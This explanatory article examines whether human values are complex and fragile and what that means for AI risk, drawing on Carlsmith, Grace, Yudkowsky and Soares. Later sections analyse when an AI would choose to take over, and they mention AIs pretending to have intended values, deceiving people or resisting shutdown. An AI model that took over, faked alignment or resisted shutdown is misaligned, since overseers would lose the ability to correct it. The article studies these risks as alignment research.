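5. So the future will lose almost all of the value it could have had.

The description length of human values supports only the first step of the argument, that errors in an AI's objective are likely. The further claims, that these errors would be catastrophic and that the AI could not be corrected, need separate evidence.

### How length leads to errors

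Suppose each bit of a specification has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A 100-bit specification is completely right 99% of the time, and a 10,000-bit specification 37% of the time. A million-bit specification has practically no chance of being completely right. But on average, one in 10,000 bits is wrong in all three, so if the share of wrong bits determines the harm, the longest specification is no worse than the others.

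Length doesn't always lead to errors. Computers routinely copy files of billions of bits without error because they can check the copy against the original. Nobody has an original of human values to check against, so people have to infer each part from what others say and do, or guess it, and they make errors in doing so. A short description of values can have the same problem, since someone who believes that one line captures everything that matters may have picked the wrong line.

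A longer description of values could add to the harm if it contained more parts that have to be right. Suppose a value has 100 parts, five of which are critical, and each part independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one critical part is wrong is then 4.9%. If the list grows to 1,000 parts but the same five are critical, the chance is still 4.9%. If the share of critical parts stays at one in 20, there are now 50 of them and the chance rises to about 40%. So we'd have to know what the extra parts do, not just how many there are.

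### What each combination implies

An error in an AI's objective can be catastrophic even if the correct values have a short description. Suppose a philosopher is 60% sure that only pleasure matters and thinks that otherwise only satisfied preferences do. She tells an AI powerful enough to rearrange the galaxy to maximize pleasure. If she is wrong, the galaxy may end up full of blissful minds that have no preferences to satisfy, and almost all the value is lost. Both theories can be stated in one line, though a program for either would be longer. Neither proving nor refuting complexity of value would therefore settle whether AI is dangerous.

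What people should do about an AI's objective depends on both properties:

| | Low error tolerance | High error tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| **Long** | A learned approximation isn't safe to optimize for strongly | A learned approximation is good enough |
| **Short** | Someone must find the exact statement and check it | Even a rough statement will do |

If human values take a long description and small errors in it do serious harm, writing them down by hand is hopeless, and learning them from data leaves errors that matter. People would then have to limit how strongly the AI optimizes or keep the ability to correct it. If the description is long but small errors do little harm, learning from data could work, and the main task is to prevent gross mistakes, such as a reversed sign or a bias shared by all the data.

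Someone who thinks values are short and fragile should care most about philosophy. It might be worth waiting decades to find the right formula, which people could then easily protect by storing several copies and comparing them. If values are short and tolerant, specifying them is a minor problem. In all four cases, people would still have to get the AI to pursue the values they had specified.

### The case for low error tolerance

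When Carlsmith looked for a formal argument for fragility in 2024, the closest he found was "extremal Goodhart". Suppose the true value and a slightly wrong version of it largely match on the outcomes that people normally choose between. A very strong optimizer searches a far larger range of outcomes, where the two may no longer be correlated. A top score on the wrong version would then be no evidence about the true value, so we should expect the chosen outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to anybody.

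The argument assumes that the correlation breaks down, and Carlsmith says the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why this happens. The results on Goodhart's law suggest that much depends on how common very large errors are. Nobody knows how common they would be in an AI's version of human values, across all the outcomes the AI could bring about.

Nothing in the argument is specific to AI, so it also applies to differences between people. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future of one perfect experience repeated forever, or of life in experience machines, both of which Yudkowsky uses as examples of lost value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about suffering. The two groups often think alike and move in the same circles, but with unlimited power one would fill the universe with bliss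 and the other might prefer it empty. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that you shouldn't trust even your own future self, because reading a book might change your values slightly.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that extreme. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, even by other people's standards. If so, some differences in values are tolerable under strong optimization, and the general argument proves too much. One could reply that AIs will differ from us far more than we differ from each other. That may be true, but the reply depends on the error being large, so it gives up the claim that any small error is catastrophic. It's also hard to know how far to trust our intuitions about other people's ideal futures, because nobody has ever had the power to create one.

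In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) draws a more hopeful conclusion from human disagreement. If people would still disagree after any amount of reflection, human values are a region, not a single point. Letting an AI with values inside that region decide the long-run future would be no worse, on average, than letting other people decide it. Even one person might reach different points in the region, depending on accidents in how they reflected.

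She also describes a wider region of values that incentives can keep in check. Even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything terrible, because it isn't in their interest. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable beings, which have less to fear from everyone else. So an AI's values don't have to match anyone's exactly, but nobody knows how close they need to be.

### Good faces and maximal faces

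Omitting a whole component of value, as in Yudkowsky's examples, is a large error, and Grace doubts that a trained AI would make it. She argues that you could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but on a website of AI-generated portraits, almost none of the faces are visibly deformed. In her view, leaving out boredom is a mistake that people make when they write down human values from memory. She guesses that writing values down this way seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now that AIs learn from large amounts of data.

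People also learn many of their values from examples. Grace therefore expects a trained AI's values to differ from the intended ones about as much as people's values differ from each other, or less if developers use more data. She says she can't describe a utility function that is close enough to a human one that an AI might have it after a lot of training, but different enough to be disastrous. She asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction a little more relative to joy.

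A mistake about which physical structures can feel anything is at least one candidate for a small error that would be catastrophic. An AI with this mistake could agree with people about every case in its training data, because everyone in the data has a brain, and still be wrong about almost every mind it creates.

Critics of the comparison with faces replied that an AI optimizing for human values would work differently from the portrait website. The website uses a network called a generator, which learned to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, couldn't tell from real photographs, and it produces typical faces. An AI that maximized its idea of value would be more like a search for the picture that the discriminator scores highest, which might not look like a face at all. When researchers search without restrictions for the image that most strongly activates part of an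 image-recognition network, they tend to get noise and fine patterns that mean nothing to a person.

The comparison's defenders pointed out that hardly anyone makes faces by maximizing a score. Engineers sample from the generator because that works, and developers of more powerful AIs could also choose methods that don't maximize a score. The critics answered that sampling only gives you more of what people already produce. To get an essay better than any in the training data, you have to search for one that scores highly on quality, and then errors in the score matter again.

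Both sides could be right about the same pair of networks. Suppose one generated picture in 1,000 is grotesque, and the discriminator mistakenly scores the grotesque ones above all the others. A single random picture is then a normal face 99.9% of the time. But if we generate several pictures and keep the one with the highest score, it is grotesque 1% of the time with ten pictures, 63% with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000. So we can't infer from the website's good faces what a strong search would find.

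It isn't obvious how to test for this. One test is to ask an AI for the most cat-like image possible, and Carlsmith reports that the results are quite reasonable. Another is to search directly for the input that a network classifies as a cat with the highest confidence. He leans towards the direct search, because people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them, and an AI may similarly be unable to identify the input it would rate highest. But he adds that we don't know what the same kind of search would find in a human.

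### Putting the goal into a maximizer

The dispute over faces is partly about how people will use what an AI has learned. A reviewer of Grace's earlier post on complexity and fragility pointed out that the usual summary of the argument also leaves out a step about use. For a slight mistake in the specification to make the future worthless, someone has to put that specification into a utility maximizer and run it.

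The reviewer thought this hidden step explained why people talked past each other. People who expect a maximizer to gain overwhelming power very quickly will say that value is fragile, while those who expect many limited systems, with incentives that keep any of them from going too far wrong, will say that it isn't. They could disagree even if they agreed completely about human values and how to measure errors.

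On the reviewer's reading, Yudkowsky's 2009 thesis doesn't require the hidden step, because it claims only that a good future needs something closely tied to human values to steer it. One argument for this is that a good future takes resources, and most other goals are better served by using those resources for something else. But humanity could do the steering, perhaps with help from AIs that ask permission before doing anything drastic. So the thesis could be true and an AI with slightly wrong values still be harmless, as long as people could correct it.

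Grace argued in an earlier post that if AI doesn't take over suddenly, the outcome depends on how fast people fix its errors compared with how fast its influence grows. Suppose AIs control 0.1% of important decisions today, this share doubles every year, and their values are 10% wrong by some suitable measure. In ten years they will control practically everything. If people halve the error every year, it will be 0.01% by then. If each halving takes five years, it will be 2.5%, and whether that is catastrophic may depend on how fragile the values are. Low error tolerance doesn't make catastrophe certain in this scenario, but it means people have to correct errors faster.

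The calculation assumes that people can see the errors. Grace acknowledges that training might accidentally produce an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to pursue its own. Its real values could be almost anything, so the error would be large and hidden from the people who were supposed to correct it.

Grace also questions whether AIs will be maximizers at all. Finding the best possible action takes too much computation for any real system, so every agent falls short of it to some degree. She imagines a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees, from a thermostat to a machine that seizes every good opportunity to control the temperature, even if this means building a mining empire. Many useful systems might be closer to the thermostat. A robot could tidy your house using an enormous set of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway,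 move North", without looking for surprising new ways to tidy it.

Grace argues that the claim about fragility counts against the claim about strong optimization, because if maximizers cause terrible results whenever their goals are slightly wrong, users have a reason to avoid them. She expects the most profitable systems to do much of what their users want without side effects bad enough to cancel the benefit. She thinks employers show a similar preference when they choose someone who predictably follows the rules over someone who pursues the company's success in unforeseen ways.

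This reason is weaker than it looks, because some of the side effects fall on other people. Grace accepts that buyers will therefore choose systems closer to maximizers than would be best for society. Also, if a single maximizer could take over the world, caution by most buyers wouldn't help much.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) respond to each of Grace's objections in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argue that existing work already answers some of them and that the others no longer apply if the argument for AI x-risk is changed slightly. They also think current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

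### Takeover with and without fragility

An AI that took over the world could no longer be corrected, but value fragility isn't always needed to explain why it would take over. Carlsmith lists four things that affect an AI's decision: how satisfied it would be without going rogue, how much it objects to the steps involved in a takeover, how much it fears failure, and how much it wants power. If a takeover is almost certain to succeed, and there are so many ways to do it that at least one involves nothing the AI objects to, even a slight desire for power is enough. An AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a future run by people could still take over for the last 1%.

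Carlsmith thinks an AI with exactly the right long-term values would probably take over too if doing so were this easy, because it could achieve more good than people who make mistakes and fight among themselves. We would lose control in either case. Fragility matters for what happens afterward, since it implies that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a future worth almost nothing to us.

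The argument requires the AI to care about the distant future. As Grace points out, someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in playing better chess.

If a takeover might fail, fragility can affect whether an AI attempts one, because the AI has to compare its ideal future with ours. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is higher than the value it places on a future run by people. If it rates our future at 0.9, it needs a chance above 90%. If its values are fragile, and people will optimize the future intensely for slightly different ones, it might rate our future at 0.01. A 2% chance of success would then be enough. People could make an attempt less attractive by credibly promising the AI some of what it wants.

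### Large errors instead of small ones

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs built with current methods will end up with strange, inhuman drives. As Carlsmith describes the argument, these drives happen to produce highly rewarded behavior in training but lead to catastrophe once an AI is powerful enough or in a different enough situation. Their favorite comparison is with natural selection, which shaped people to leave descendants but produced people who invented condoms. No one could have predicted the invention of ice cream from our ancestors' tastes in food, either.

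This argument doesn't depend on small errors being catastrophic. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book doesn't argue very hard for the old fragility thesis because with current technology "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in training but are best satisfied by something very far from what its designers hoped for, rather than one that cares about love, happiness and novelty but leaves out music and freedom.

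If he is right, a value's tolerance for small errors is not very reassuring, because a string that is still acceptable with 100 of its 1,000 bits wrong won't be acceptable with 500 wrong. The description length of human values also matters less, since the errors come from how training shapes an AI's motives and would arise even if people knew exactly what they wanted.

Carlsmith is unsure that the drives will be so strange. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't make them want it. Modern AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are likely to have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in their development, and training can build on those. He also objects to counting bizarre behavior as evidence that alignment is hard while ignoring the cases in which AIs behave well in unfamiliar situations. Still, he finds it plausible that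 an AI's real motives would look quite alien if we understood them.

### Motives that reject dangerous actions

Carlsmith then asks whether alien motives would doom us. For the sake of argument he grants that long-term goals are fragile under extreme optimization, and he accepts that current methods are likely to get such goals at least slightly wrong. But he thinks developers should be building AIs that follow instructions safely, not AIs that people could trust to run the universe. (He wrote this shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic.)

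A safe assistant needs motives that make it reject certain actions, and Carlsmith expects these to tolerate more error than long-term goals do. He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same honest behavior in training. The second AI might judge some odd cases differently, but people's concepts of honesty also differ. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, you needn't expect Bob to lie there just because his concept of honesty differs slightly from hers.

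An honest agent of this kind refuses to lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. It uses honesty to rule out actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, so it never looks for the action that scores highest on its concept of honesty. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which takes a less accurate concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible. An AI that did search for the action that scores highest on its concept of honesty might do something very odd, but there is no particular reason why that would involve seizing power.

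Rejecting forbidden actions is harder for an AI that also pursues a long-term goal, such as making money over the next ten years. Its search for profitable plans favors any harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover. Suppose it randomly fails to recognize one in 10,000 forbidden plans. If 100 forbidden plans would make more money than any permitted one, it has about a 1% chance of overlooking at least one. If there are 100,000 such plans, it will overlook about ten and probably carry out one of those.

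Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems with his approach. He would reduce it partly by limiting what the AI can do, which leaves fewer dangerous plans for it to find. The other is how much weight to give the prohibitions. The AI will break them when enough is at stake if they have too little weight, but it may become too cautious to be useful if they have too much. Neither problem depends on whether the AI's long-term goals are close to ours.

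Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI which accepts correction is a better aim for now than one with perfect values, but they expect attempts to build one to fail too. In their view, an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that such an AI still won't attempt a takeover if its other motives and the risk of failure outweigh its desire for more. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their book that takeover would involve almost no effort or risk for the AI. That might be true of a superintelligence, but it's less likely for the AIs of intermediate ability that he hopes will help with safety research.

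The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether safe behavior is itself fragile. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen an argument that a slight change in what makes an AI safe would probably lead it to seize power, even if it behaved identically in training. Such an argument would also have to explain why AIs have generalized as well as they have. In 2025 he knew of AIs that had deceived people or resisted shutdown, but he thought their reasons were mostly understandable, such as finishing a task. He hadn't seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

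Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that good behavior today is much evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. They argue that current AIs only occasionally face situations radically unlike their training, while a superintelligence would face them constantly because it would have more options. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen but doesn't think it has to. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more options. If an AI became more capable and gained dangerous options at the same time, developers would be relying on a more capable system than the one they had tested.
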